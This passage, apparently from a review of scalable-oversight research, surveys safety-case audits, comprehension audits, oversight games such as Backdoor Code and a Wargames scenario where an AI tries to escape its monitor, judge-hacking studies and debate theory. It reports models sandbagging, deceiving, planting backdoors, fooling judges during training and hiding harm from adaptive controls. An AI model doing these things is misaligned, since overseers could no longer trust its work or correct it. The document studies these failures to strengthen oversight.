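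There is little direct evidence of how often people catch mistakes in AI-written research. *Preparing for Automated Alignment* describes a plan to give safety researchers faulty work, or a faulty model, and see whether they notice the flaws. If they missed simple ones, nobody should expect them to catch subtle ones. The author now thinks the plan mostly doesn't work in its current form, though a similar experiment might.

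### Reviewing a written safety case

People have done better at auditing a written argument. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) reviews one that Google DeepMind published for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. Scheming means covertly pursuing aims that the developers do not share. The company argued that a model could cause severe harm this way only if it had both stealth on a par with the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation. It cited tests as evidence that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not have both.

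Six reviewers worked on the case one day a week for three months, with little input from the company. They found that the case did not define severe harm or state whether its argument covered only the model or also its attached tools and memory. "Internal deployment" could have meant use by a few researchers or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees.

The reviewers also looked for counter-examples to the claim that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, bad code at the trading firm Knight Capital sent over four million orders in 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $460 million. Neither accident involved stealth. In each case, someone with the right access made one change that the normal checks failed to stop.

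CrowdStrike is the better example, because Knight Capital's loss was below the $1 billion threshold the reviewers used for severe harm. Both incidents were honest mistakes, so they don't show that a saboteur could easily get such a change approved. But they undermine Google DeepMind's premise that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. A saboteur might only need to make a harmful change look like an ordinary mistake.

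Barrett and colleagues then built three counter-cases, structured arguments that the safety case does not justify using the model:

- **The tests cannot carry the conclusion.** They show how the model behaved on particular tasks, while the claim is that it lacks a dangerous ability. The company did not show that the model wasn't sandbagging.
- **Human oversight may be weaker than the case assumes.** AI systems work faster than employees, can repeat the same error in many places and may produce more than people can review. Reviewers also get tired, ignore frequent alerts and trust automated systems too readily.
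- **Testing the product is not enough.** Aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries also require evidence about the organisation and how it works.

Possible sandbagging is a serious objection because the UK auditors did so badly at detecting it. Overall, the reviewers judged that the tests only weakly supported the claim that the model lacked these abilities in real use.

The reviewers had less access to the model than team 4 in Anthropic's game, yet they found important gaps. The argument was short enough to read in full, and a single counter-example can refute a general claim. But refuting the argument does not show that the model is dangerous, and the reviewers could not tell whether Google DeepMind had ever based a decision on the case. The work was also slow, taking about four person-months, and the review appeared ten months after the company's June 2025 description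 of the model.

### Code that fewer people read

The volume of AI output is already a problem inside the companies that build AI. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites company reports that AI writes 75% of new code at Google, 80% at OpenAI and more than 80% at Anthropic. Much of this code helps to build the next models. Daniel Selsam, the OpenAI researcher who reported several bugs in Lean's kernel, has written, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Humans may therefore lose oversight of AI output because there is too much to check, long before it becomes too difficult for experts to understand.

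The companies do not publish data on how carefully their staff read AI-written code, so Bodkin and colleagues studied open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. They compared early 2024, before AI coding agents were common, with the three quarters up to June 2026. By the end, the median regular contributor submitted 183% more code.

Throughout the period, somebody other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of changes with no sign of AI use. For changes with signs of AI use, the share was typically about eight percentage points lower, but this gap disappears when the figures are weighted by contributor. For accounts that submit hundreds of changes each quarter, usually with automation tools, the review rate fell from about 50% to below 30%, or to about 40% among projects that were active throughout.

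Human reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of the early 2024 rate for changes with signs of AI use, and to 46% for the rest. A rough calculation suggests that reviewers were spreading a similar amount of attention over far more code. If total output grew as much as the median contributor's, each project had about 2.8 times as much code, which at 46% of the old rate would receive around 1.3 times as many comments.

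These figures are only indirect evidence of understanding. A reviewer can read code carefully without commenting, and repetitive code needs fewer comments per line. Only 17% of changes showed detectable AI use by the end, so the other group probably contains a lot of AI-written code too. Practices inside the companies may be better or worse than in public projects.

### An examination before work continues

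Bodkin and colleagues propose testing directly whether people understand the work they are responsible for. In a comprehension audit, independent auditors choose a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to how a model is trained, and study it before telling the people responsible. Those people then have to explain it at short notice in a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes. They may use AI tools to find and display the work, but not to answer questions.

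At least one person must thoroughly understand each important part of the design, the code and the process behind it. The group must also be familiar with the results. Nobody has to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, since no one in the field knows this.

If the group fails, development of that work and any release that depends on it stop until the people responsible show that they understand the work. After repeated failures, the unit loses permission to release anything and has to withdraw affected releases. Individuals face no punishment, which should reduce the temptation to bluff.

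As with chip inspections, random selection reduces the number of audits needed but works best when failures are common. If people do not understand a quarter of the work, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of including at least one such piece. If the share is 5%, the same chance requires 90 audits. If one piece of work in 1,000 contains a hidden backdoor, 17 random audits have only a 1.7% chance of even selecting it.

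An oral examination should be good at exposing people who approved work without reading it. They may describe the work's purpose but struggle to explain why it fails on a certain input or why they rejected an alternative. Auditors can follow up a vague answer and compare it with records from the time. Expecting an examination may also change how people work. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked automated advice more carefully.

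But a team can understand its work and still get it wrong. Under the proposed grading rules, errors of scientific judgement do not count as failures of comprehension, so a team could pass by clearly explaining a bad experiment. A sincere explanation can also describe what the code is meant to do instead of what it does. In Philipp's SSH software, an AI agent had swapped two fields in a formula. Someone who understood the protocol well could have explained the correct formula without noticing that the code differed.

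The people responsible may also have learned about the code from the AI that wrote it. If that AI left out a flaw, by accident or on purpose, they could repeat its explanation fluently and still be wrong. Auditors who also use AI to prepare could get the same false account. Bodkin and colleagues require auditors to base their verdict on their own understanding, but that does not help if both sides' understanding comes from that account. Auditors would do better to choose a few critical passages and have people work through the code line by line, though this would cover only a tiny part of it.

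The proposal also puts a greater burden on companies as they automate more. When AI writes most of the code, a company can pass only by reading more of it or producing less, and its competitors may do neither. Bodkin and colleagues think the strongest answer is external rules that bind every company. Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to giving outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, but this commitment does not include testing what the companies' staff understand.

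No company has tried comprehension audits yet. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a pilot with 22 audits would take three months, about 1,000 hours of auditors' time (some 45 hours per audit) and 150 hours of staff time. If the pilot found no gaps, the auditors could not tell whether the staff understood their work or the examination was too easy. A method borrowed from the auditing games would help. Some staff could take the examination on code they had never read, and the auditors would have to spot them.

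## Oversight games: measuring how the capability gap affects success

An auditing game like Anthropic's shows how well particular auditors did against one model, but not how they would do against a more capable one. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, which Engels and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, is the most direct attempt so far to measure this. They had AI models play four games in which one model oversees another that is trying to defeat it, then used the results to predict how well oversight would work across larger capability gaps.

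### Elo ratings for overseers and adversaries

Engels and colleagues used Elo ratings, a system devised for chess. It gives each player a number, and the difference between two players' numbers predicts who will win. If the overseer is rated *E*_G and its adversary *E*_H, the overseer wins with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((*E*_H − *E*_G)/400)).

Two sides with equal ratings each have a 50% chance of winning. A side rated 200 points higher than its opponent has a 76% chance, and a side rated 400 points higher has a 91% chance. These chances depend only on the difference between the two ratings, so adding 100 points to every rating would not change them.

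Each model has two ratings in each game, one as overseer and one as adversary, because a model may be good at lying but bad at noticing lies. Engels and colleagues compared both ratings with the model's general ability, which they estimated from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. Those votes partly reflect which style people like, so they measure ability imperfectly.

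They expected skill at a game to depend on general ability in three stages. Below some level *g*₁, a model can't really play, and its rating stays flat. Between *g*₁ and a higher level *g*₂, each extra point of general ability adds a fixed number of points (the slope) to the game rating. Above *g*₂ the rating is flat again because nobody can play any better, as in noughts and crosses, where two perfect players always draw.

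A simple counting game showed all three stages. Two players take turns adding between one and four to a running total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. The models wrote programs to play it. The weakest models wrote poor programs, stronger ones did steadily better, and performance levelled off among the best models once they had found the winning strategy of bringing the total to 1, 6, 11, 16 and 21.

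### Four games

In the party game Mafia, five villagers, who act as the overseers, try to work out which of the six players is secretly the Mafia. The Mafia eliminates a player each night, and everyone votes to eliminate a suspect each day.

In the debate game, two models argue for opposite answers to a question over three rounds, and another model judges who is right. The judge is the overseer, and the debaters count as adversaries.

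In Backdoor Code, the adversary alters a short program so that it still passes its normal tests but gives a wrong result for one input the adversary has chosen. The overseer reads the program, without its comments, and decides whether it contains a backdoor.

Wargames is set at a fictional company, OpenMind, that has nearly built an AI system as capable as people. The adversary plays this system and tries to gain trust and escape, while the overseer plays the company's monitor. Each submits five actions per simulated month. A third model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, narrates what happens and decides after five months whether the system has escaped.

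Greater general ability helped overseers more than adversaries in three of the four games. In Mafia, both sides improved, but overseers improved faster. In debate and Wargames, overseers improved while adversaries hardly did. In Backdoor Code, adversaries gained more than overseers. The more capable adversaries were better at producing a backdoor that worked, but their working backdoors were no harder to spot.

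### Why the starting level matters

A steep slope does not guarantee that the overseer wins, since the adversary may start far ahead. Suppose that at some reference level of general ability the overseer's rating is *a*_G and the adversary's is *a*_H, and that their slopes are *m*_G and *m*_H. If the overseer is *x* points above the reference level and the adversary is a further Δ points above the overseer, the adversary leads by

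(*a*_H − *a*_G) + (*m*_H − *m*_G)*x* + *m*_H Δ.

The first term is the head start the game gives one side. The second grows as both models improve, and favours the side with the steeper slope. The third is the effect of the capability gap.

In an invented example with the same pattern as Backdoor Code, the overseer starts 200 points ahead but gains only half a point for each point of general ability, while the adversary gains a full point. If the two models are equally capable, the overseer's lead disappears once both have improved by 400 points, but an auditor who tested only today's models would conclude that oversight works.

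In debate and Wargames, *m*_H is close to zero, so the third term almost vanishes. According to the fitted lines, success in these games depends mainly on the overseer's ability, and a more capable adversary is barely more dangerous. Engels and colleagues recommend looking for oversight methods that give the overseer both a head start and the steeper slope.

### A chain of overseers

Engels and colleagues also studied what they call nested scalable oversight, a chain in which each model that passes its check goes on to oversee a somewhat stronger one. The chain fails if any step fails. If the steps are independent, its chance of success is therefore the product of the chances of success at each step.

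The formula is simplest when both slopes are 1. Let Δ be the gap in general ability between the first overseer and the final target, and let *D* be the target's lead over the first overseer in game rating. An adversary only as capable as the first overseer would be Δ points weaker than the target, so its lead would be *D* − Δ. In a chain of *n* equal steps, each adversary is Δ/*n* points more capable than its overseer, which makes its lead *D* − Δ + Δ/*n*. This lead stays the same along the chain because both ratings rise together. The whole chain therefore succeeds with probability

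[1 / (1 + 10^((*D* − Δ + Δ/*n*)/400))]^*n*.

The table applies this to a general gap of 400 points.

| First overseer's rating compared with the target's | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 points ahead | 90.9% | 94.0% | 93.8% | 93.2% |
| Level | 50.0% | 57.7% | 55.7% | 52.0% |
| 400 points behind | 9.1% | 5.8% | 3.2% | 1.7% |

In the middle row, an overseer would beat an adversary of equal general ability ten times in eleven. Splitting the capability gap into two smaller steps works better than taking one large step. The overseer wins each of the two steps with a probability of 76%, and so wins both with a probability of 57.7%. With more than two steps, the extra chances to fail outweigh the benefit of smaller gaps.

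In the bottom row, the overseer has no advantage over an equally capable adversary. Its chance of success at each step is at most 50%, however small the step, so each added step makes the whole chain less likely to succeed. Nesting can extend oversight across a larger capability gap only if the overseer already has an advantage at equal capability.

Even the best figure in the table is low by the standards of other dangerous technologies. Engels and colleagues cite a US limit of one aircraft fatality per 100,000 flight hours. If developers ran a chain with a 94% success rate for each new generation of AI, and a single failure meant permanent loss of control, they would have about an even chance of getting through 11 generations.

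### The 400-point results

Engels and colleagues ran the same kind of calculation with the lines fitted to their own games, choosing the best number of steps for each. At a gap of 400 points, the predicted success rates were 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for Backdoor Code and 9.4% for Wargames. The rates generally fall as the gap grows. In a post about an earlier version of the paper, they said success fell to almost nothing at gaps of around 1,000 points, but in the latest version the debate curve levels off at about 50%.

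Debate ranks first partly because guessing succeeds more often in it. A judge who guesses at random picks the right debater half the time, whereas random play almost never wins the other three games. Debate's 51.7% success rate with the oversight chain is therefore barely better than guessing without it.

The 400-point figures are also extrapolations. They come from extending straight lines beyond the data, although in theory the lines should eventually flatten. The weakest of the 14 models, Llama 3.2 3B, had an Arena rating of 1103, and the strongest, a version of ChatGPT-4o, had 1377, so no model faced an opponent more than 274 points above it. Engels and colleagues ran most of the experiments between February and April 2025, and all the models are now far behind the best available.

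The games are simple. Many of the backdoors would be obvious to a human programmer, but a real attacker could spread one over several files. The models deceived because researchers told them to, so the results may not carry over to a model with its own reasons to deceive. Wargames tests whether a model can write a plan that another model accepts in a story. Its narrator kept reusing ideas, and a scientist called Dr Anya Sharma, apparently borrowed from a chatbot website, appeared in 12% of the transcripts.

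Some of the slopes are also unstable. In the earlier version of Wargames, adversaries improved with general ability, but in the latest version their line is almost flat. In debate, judges improved clearly on three sets of questions but hardly at all on a fourth, made up of yes-or-no questions. The slope for debate may therefore depend as much on the questions as on debate itself.

### Are the steps independent?

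Multiplying the success rates is correct only if the outcome of one step doesn't affect the chance of success at the next. Engels and colleagues tested each step separately and warn that dependence between steps could either compound errors or reduce them.

*Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) shows how much the overlap between models' errors can matter in a related problem, where several models' answers combine into one. Suppose ten models are each right on 90% of problems, and the combined answer is right only if all ten are. The combined answer is right 90% of the time if the models all fail on the same problems, 35% of the time if their errors are independent, and never if each fails on a different tenth of the problems.

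*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models from the same family often share errors, and that a later model in a chain can sometimes correct an earlier one's mistake. Both effects would make a chain more reliable than the product of its steps' success rates. But a model might pass inspection with a flaw too small to count as a failure, and then be a worse overseer than its rating implies.

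The calculation also assumes that a successful step produces a trustworthy overseer, which none of the four games tests. When a villager identifies the Mafia or a monitor finds a backdoor, the model responsible is still untrustworthy. Developers would have to retrain or replace it and then show that the result was safe, and the formula does not include the probability that they would succeed.

Evidence from real use cannot fill this gap yet. Bodkin and colleagues found no documented case of a leading AI company using this kind of scalable oversight in production.

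### Newer models in similar games

Nobody appears to have retested the whole ranking by repeating all four games with newer models. Later studies of Mafia and debate suggest that a model's general ability poorly predicts how well it oversees.

Costa and Vicente (2025), in *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose*, reduced Mafia to a single exchange between three players. A detective knows who the mafioso is and says so, the mafioso denies it, and a villager must decide whom to believe. Costa and Vicente gave each of ten models three scores: *m* for deceiving as the mafioso, *d* for disclosing the truth as the detective, and *v* for detecting the lie as the villager. They modelled the mafioso's chance of winning, *p*, as

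log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *v* × (*m* − *d*).

A villager with a high *v* responds strongly to the difference between a good liar and a good witness, while a villager with *v* = 0 votes at random. Over 14,000 games, the small model Grok 3 Mini was the best detector, with 85.7% accuracy. The much more capable Claude Sonnet 4 scored 50.6%, which was no better than chance and worse than Llama 3.1 8B, one of the weaker models that Engels and colleagues tested.

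This conflicts with the steep slope for overseers in the original Mafia game, but the tasks differ. Five villagers can pool clues over several days, whereas Costa and Vicente's villager must quickly decide which of two players to believe. Other evidence also suggests that detection can lag behind deception. *WOLF* (2025) reviews several earlier games in which models lied convincingly but were poor at noticing lies.

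Foaster's *Round-robin results, role-conditioned Elo, and early behavior signals* describes a tournament of Werewolf, a close relative of Mafia, in which seven models received separate ratings as wolf and as villager. GPT-5 won 96.7% of its games. The Decoder reports that, as a werewolf, it manipulated the other players 93% of the time on both of the first two days. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate fell from 60% on the first day to 44% on the second, although it was an excellent villager. If the best models keep improving at deception, the gentle slope for adversaries in the 2025 data may be too optimistic. But seven models, each playing ten matches against each of the others, are too few to establish a new slope.

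### Debate with a weaker judge

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested debate on much newer models. One model proposed an answer to a programming problem or logic puzzle, and a second copy of that model, the critic, agreed or disagreed. A weaker judge then decided whether the answer was correct. The last column of the table shows how much better the judge did with a critic than when the proposer argued alone, on a 100-point scale that gives right and wrong answers equal weight.

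| Debater | Judge | Problems the debater solves alone | Problems the judge solves alone | Gain from debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 |

The first and third pairs have almost the same gap in problem-solving ability, yet debate helped greatly in one and not measurably in the other. The critic's advantage over the judge in telling right answers from wrong ones was a better predictor of success. The judge also had to check the critic's claims for debate to work, and in the two pairs where debate failed, it mostly summarised them instead. Elasky and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis because there were only five pairs.

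A large gap can therefore help the overseer when one of the stronger models is working for the overseer. A single Elo difference between judge and debaters can't represent this, because it counts all of the debaters' ability as a threat.

The best oversight method may also depend on how weak the judge is, so a ranking measured with one group of judges may be wrong for another. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compared debate with a method in which two advisers work through their disagreement. The collaborative method was 6.3 percentage points better with the weakest judges, but 3.7 and 2.8 points worse with two stronger groups. These figures come from one pair of advisers, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.

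### The gap or the overseer's own ability?

The effect of a wider capability gap is easily confused with the effect of a worse overseer, because weakening the overseer produces both. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge that scored it. The trained model learned to get wrong answers past the judge, and learned this faster when they weakened the judge further. Adding a round of debate made up for the weaker judge. The experiment can't show whether the model learned faster because the gap was wider or because the judge was worse.

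Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, tried to separate them. Wang trained two small models on school mathematics problems and rewarded them when an AI judge accepted their answers. One planned comparison paired a model with 0.5 billion parameters with a judge about six times its size, and a model with 1.5 billion with a judge about five times its size. If the gap mattered most, the smaller model should have taken longer to fool its judge, because that judge had the larger lead. Instead, it fooled its judge 3.5 times sooner than the larger model did. A second planned comparison gave the same result.

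The better a judge was at recognising correct solutions before training, the less thoroughly the models fooled it. Even the strongest judge accepted some well-written but wrong solutions, including one that added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31. Wang had only 12 combinations of model and judge and could not formally separate the two explanations. All but one of the judges were also at least as large as the model they judged, so the study provides little evidence about much weaker overseers. But the result fits the flat lines for adversaries in debate and Wargames, where the overseer's own ability mattered more than the gap.

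Instructions can matter more than either. In *The Oversight Gap*, Xu (2026) gave nine AI monitors transcripts in which an assistant might have revealed another customer's data. In the easiest cases, the leak was obvious to anyone who looked for it, such as a blood type, "O+", given as a delivery address. A 20-line program caught every one. The monitors averaged 60.9%, where guessing gives 50%, and the more capable ones did not do noticeably better. When Xu told them to check whether each value was the right kind for its field, their average rose from 58.9% to 83.8%. If an oversight game gave such monitors low ratings, those ratings would reflect poor instructions more than a lack of ability.

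Xu also gives a limit that no amount of ability can overcome. If clean and leaking transcripts are equally common, the best possible accuracy is

½ + ½ × TV,

where TV (the total variation distance) measures how different the two kinds of transcript are. It is 1 if they never look the same and 0 if there is no statistical difference between them. At 0, every monitor is guessing. An overseer in that position needs more evidence, for example a second run with the other customer's data changed.

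### People as overseers

These results don't show where a person would fall on the scale, because Elo ratings compare only the players who take part, and Engels and colleagues' players were all AI models. *Hidden in Plain Text* (2026) notes that an earlier set of ratings for AI models in Werewolf is likewise not comparable to human play.

Weak models may also be poor substitutes for human judges. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate claims about unfamiliar scientific and technological developments. The debates raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Small open models, also far weaker than the debaters, showed no comparable gain in most settings. Among stronger AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, although that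 drop could be due to chance. The human judges had more room to improve because about half began with a mistaken belief about the topic. Even so, a curve fitted to small models' results could badly mispredict how well people would judge.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, tested simple ways of helping people check an AI system's answers and found no overall advantage. After doing research online, participants became more confident in the system's answers, even the wrong ones. Recchia and colleagues call for tests of whether oversight methods still work as problems get harder and models more capable. For human overseers, that would mean repeating something like the 2025 games with human participants.

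### Controlling the failure rate directly

A developer may not need to predict success from the capability gap at all. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adjust the strictness of oversight according to how often it fails. A strong agent proposes several actions, always including a safe default such as doing nothing. Several weaker overseers score them, and an action incurs a penalty if its scores differ from those of the default. The system then chooses the action with the highest value after subtracting λ times the penalty. After each action, it updates λ by the rule

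new λ = old λ + η × (loss − α),

where the loss is 1 if the action caused harm and 0 if it did not, α is the failure rate the developer will accept, and η sets the size of the adjustment. With α at 5%, one harmful action raises λ by 0.95η, and each harmless one lowers it by 0.05η. It takes 19 harmless actions to cancel one harmful one, which keeps the long-run rate at or below one in 20. If harm becomes more frequent, λ rises until the agent does nothing but the safe default.

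This guarantee holds however capable the agent is. In a test on software tasks, weaker overseers kept the failure rate close to the chosen level even though a stronger agent was trying to do harm. But the system has to learn about each harmful action after it happens. If the agent hides the harm, λ falls when it should rise. The guarantee also covers only an average over many actions, so it offers little protection against a single irreversible action.

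## Debate and interactive proofs: how a weak judge can check a strong searcher

The oversight games measured how well particular models supervised one another, but the same weak overseer might do better with a better method. Complexity theory, which sorts problems by the time and memory needed to solve them, helps show how much better. In theory, a judge can settle questions far too hard for it to solve alone if two strong AI systems argue about them under the right rules.

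### Loopholes as certificates

Suppose a tax plan consists of 50 yes-or-no choices, such as whether to route a payment through a subsidiary. There are 2^50 possible plans, or about 10^15. A computer that tests a million plans a second would need about 36 years to try them all, but only a millionth of a second to confirm a loophole that someone else had found.

The question "Does this rule set have a loophole?" therefore belongs to the class of questions called NP. Whenever the answer to an NP question is yes, a computer can quickly check a short certificate that proves it. "Quickly" means the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's size, such as its square or cube. Questions that a computer can answer quickly without a certificate form the class P.

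The question "Is this rule set free of loopholes?" belongs to coNP, which means that every "no" has a short certificate, in this case a single loophole. Nobody knows of a short certificate for "yes" that works in general, and most complexity theorists believe there is none. Pérez-Acle's gatekeeper faced programs that might run forever. A search for loopholes would eventually end, but far too late to be useful. Solvers can sometimes certify that no solution exists, as in Philipp's experiments, but on hard problems their certificates can become impractically long.

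Other questions involve several rounds of move and countermove. One example is whether the drafters can amend a rule so that no plan defeats it. Producing an amendment does not settle this, because some plan may still defeat it, and even then a better amendment may exist. If drafters and tax planners take turns, and the number of turns grows with the size of the rules, the question can be as hard as any in PSPACE, the class of questions that a computer can answer with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE includes all of NP and coNP.

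### Two debaters and one disputed step

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI systems to argue in front of a human judge. Two systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements. The judge picks the system that gave the most true and useful information, and training rewards the winner and penalizes the loser. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

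A debate about loopholes can be very short. Alice says that the rule set has none, and Bob earns a reward if he shows one. The judge tests Bob's plan, or declares Alice the winner if he has none. The question about amendments takes one more move. Alice proposes an amendment, Bob looks for a plan that defeats it, and the judge again tests a single plan. Irving and colleagues proved that with enough moves and perfect play, a judge limited to quick checks can get the right answer to any question in PSPACE. They present this as an analogy, since real models do not play perfectly and people are less reliable than algorithms.

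Debate also works when there is no single plan to show. Suppose Alice has run a program for a billion steps and reports a result that Bob says is wrong. The judge can check one step but cannot rerun the program, so Alice states what the program's memory contained after 500 million steps. If Bob agrees, the error must come later, and if he disagrees, it must come earlier. Either way, the disputed stretch is now half as long, and it begins with a state that both accept and ends with one that Bob rejects.

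Ten such exchanges leave about a million steps in dispute, 20 leave about 1,000, and 30 leave one. The judge carries out that step and sees who was right. A program a thousand times as long would need ten more exchanges.

The human no longer needs to be as capable as the AI, but the AI's rival does. Bob has to know the correct contents of memory at every midpoint, so he must be able to run the program. In the debate about loopholes, he must be able to find any loophole that Alice could find and hide. If he can't, the judge will accept a false claim even though the debate appeared to go well. Developers can make the rivals equally capable by using two copies of one model, but the copies are likely to overlook the same flaws.

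The judge may have to read remarkably little. In a version that Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, analyse, Alice writes down the result of every elementary operation in a calculation, and Bob points to one that is wrong. For a calculation with *s* operations, the judge needs to read at most

log₂ *s* + 3

bits, which identify the operation and give its output and two inputs. For a billion operations, that is 33 bits. Bob makes one move instead of 30, but Alice has to write out a billion results. The formula also counts only what the judge reads. A person may need hours to understand a single step of a legal or scientific argument.

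### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

*Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes research at OpenAI in late 2019 on how non-experts could get correct answers from experts. The research on debate uncovered what is now called the obfuscated-arguments problem. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) explains that a dishonest debater could build a long, complicated argument to which the honest debater had no short reply.

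Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, use prime numbers to illustrate the problem. Suppose Alice claims that a 2,048-bit number is prime, when it is really the product of two large primes, as in an RSA key. Bob can run a fast test which shows that she is wrong, but the test does not reveal the factors. Alice divides the numbers up to her number's square root into ten ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. One of these ten claims is false, and Bob has to say which.

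He can only guess. If he guesses correctly, Alice divides that range into ten smaller ones and he has to guess again, about 300 times in a row. Questioning Alice would not help, because she doesn't know where the factor is either.

In this example, the judge could accept the fast test. The problem is worse when Bob has good reason to doubt a conclusion but the judge can't check that reason. Alice might defend a large program by making 10,000 statements about its parts, and Bob might be confident, based on similar programs, that at least one statement is false without knowing which. If he has to name the false statement, dishonest debaters can win by making their arguments long, but if general doubts are enough, he can defeat honest arguments too.

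An earlier design avoids this by making Alice write out her whole argument in steps that a human could judge. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) showed that an honest debater can then win with a manageable amount of computation, even against a liar who uses exponentially more. The 2018 proposal had assumed that the honest debater could also simulate exponentially many steps. Under this design, however, Alice would have to document every part of a large program in advance, and avoiding that work was much of debate's appeal.

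Prover-estimator debate, which first appeared in 2025, keeps the argument short and changes what Bob has to do:

1. Alice, the prover, answers the question and divides her argument into a few subclaims.
2. Bob, the estimator, says how likely the subclaims are to be true.
3. Alice chooses one subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
4. They repeat the process on that subclaim until they reach something simple enough for a human to judge.

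When Alice correctly says whether one of Bob's probabilities is too high or too low, she gains, and he loses, in proportion to his error. In the prime-number example, Bob can say that each range is 90% likely to contain no factor, but that one range must contain a factor. Alice can pick a range and say that 90% is too low. She will usually be right, but Bob's error is only ten percentage points. If she does this again, the next error is about one point. Bob no longer has to find the flaw, and Alice gains very little unless she knows something that he doesn't.

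An honest Alice, who knows that all her subclaims are true, can keep saying that Bob's doubts are too strong, and the human eventually confirms this. Rewards increase each round, so she comes out ahead even if Bob misstates his probabilities until the end.

### What the guarantee assumes

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that this works under several conditions. Whichever answer is correct must have a proof that a computer could check with occasional help from human judgement. The method therefore covers only part of PSPACE, and it can certify a rule set as free of loopholes only if such a proof exists. Alice must also be able to answer every subquestion that her argument might raise, and the human must judge the final question correctly.

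Bob needs more computing power than Alice. The computation he needs includes a factor of 2^(3*q*) for *q* subclaims, which is 64 for two and about a billion for ten. In practice, each argument would have to divide into very few subclaims at a time.

The most restrictive condition is stability. An argument is stable with parameter ρ if, whenever each subclaim has at most an ε probability of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρ × ε probability of changing. For example, if two-thirds of studies find a drug effective, ρ is 4 for the claim that most of them do, so a 1% doubt about each study creates at most a 4% doubt about that claim. But if a safety argument has 1,000 steps that must all be right, ρ is 1,000, and a 1% doubt about each step could leave the conclusion with no support.

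Claims that no flaw remains often have this fragile form, because a single flaw refutes them. Dividing the argument into halves does not avoid the problem. For a billion-step computation, ρ is only 2 at each of the 30 levels, but on a scale where the last round is worth up to 1, the theorem then guarantees an honest Alice an average reward of just 1/2^31, which would be too small to be useful for training.

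The method therefore rejects some true arguments, but this is safer than accepting false ones. A false argument still receives little reward if it is unstable. No experiment has yet shown how many useful arguments would qualify. The original definition of stability also contained an error that invalidated the main theorem until a later version corrected it.

### Honest debaters who steer the judge

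Even if honesty always won a debate, the debaters could still influence what the judge believes by choosing which true statements to make, how to frame them and what order to present them in. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) study this in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, using a mathematical model where Alice reports a long series of probabilities. The judge rejects a report only if it is off by more than a fixed tolerance.

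Alice can shift each report slightly and still win. The shifts convey information about something the judge did not ask about, and the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues have Bob look for small deviations that persist across many reports. This limits Alice's freedom but gives the judge more to check.

They did not test human judges. In an audit, an AI could report only genuine flaws but begin with minor ones in one company's product, and so mislead the auditors about where to spend their time. Checking whether each flaw is real would not reveal the bias.

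### Questioning a single model

A judge may be able to check a strong AI without a rival AI to argue against it. In an interactive proof, a weak verifier questions one powerful prover, using random choices that the prover can't predict. The conference version of *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* cites a theorem that a verifier limited to quick computations can check any claim in PSPACE this way. In principle, that includes the claim that a rule set has no loophole. But the rules must have an exact mathematical form, and the prover may need an impossible amount of computing power.

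Freivalds' test shows how random questions can replace a long calculation. Suppose an AI multiplies two tables of numbers, *A* and *B*, each with 1,000 rows and columns, and says the product is *C*. Repeating the calculation by the usual method takes a billion multiplications. The verifier can instead choose a random list *r* of 1,000 zeros and ones and check whether *A*(*Br*) equals *Cr*, which takes at most three million multiplications. If *C* contains any error, it fails this test at least half the time, so its chance of passing 20 tests, each with a new random list, is less than one in a million. A more capable AI can't improve these odds, because it has to state *C* before it learns *r*.

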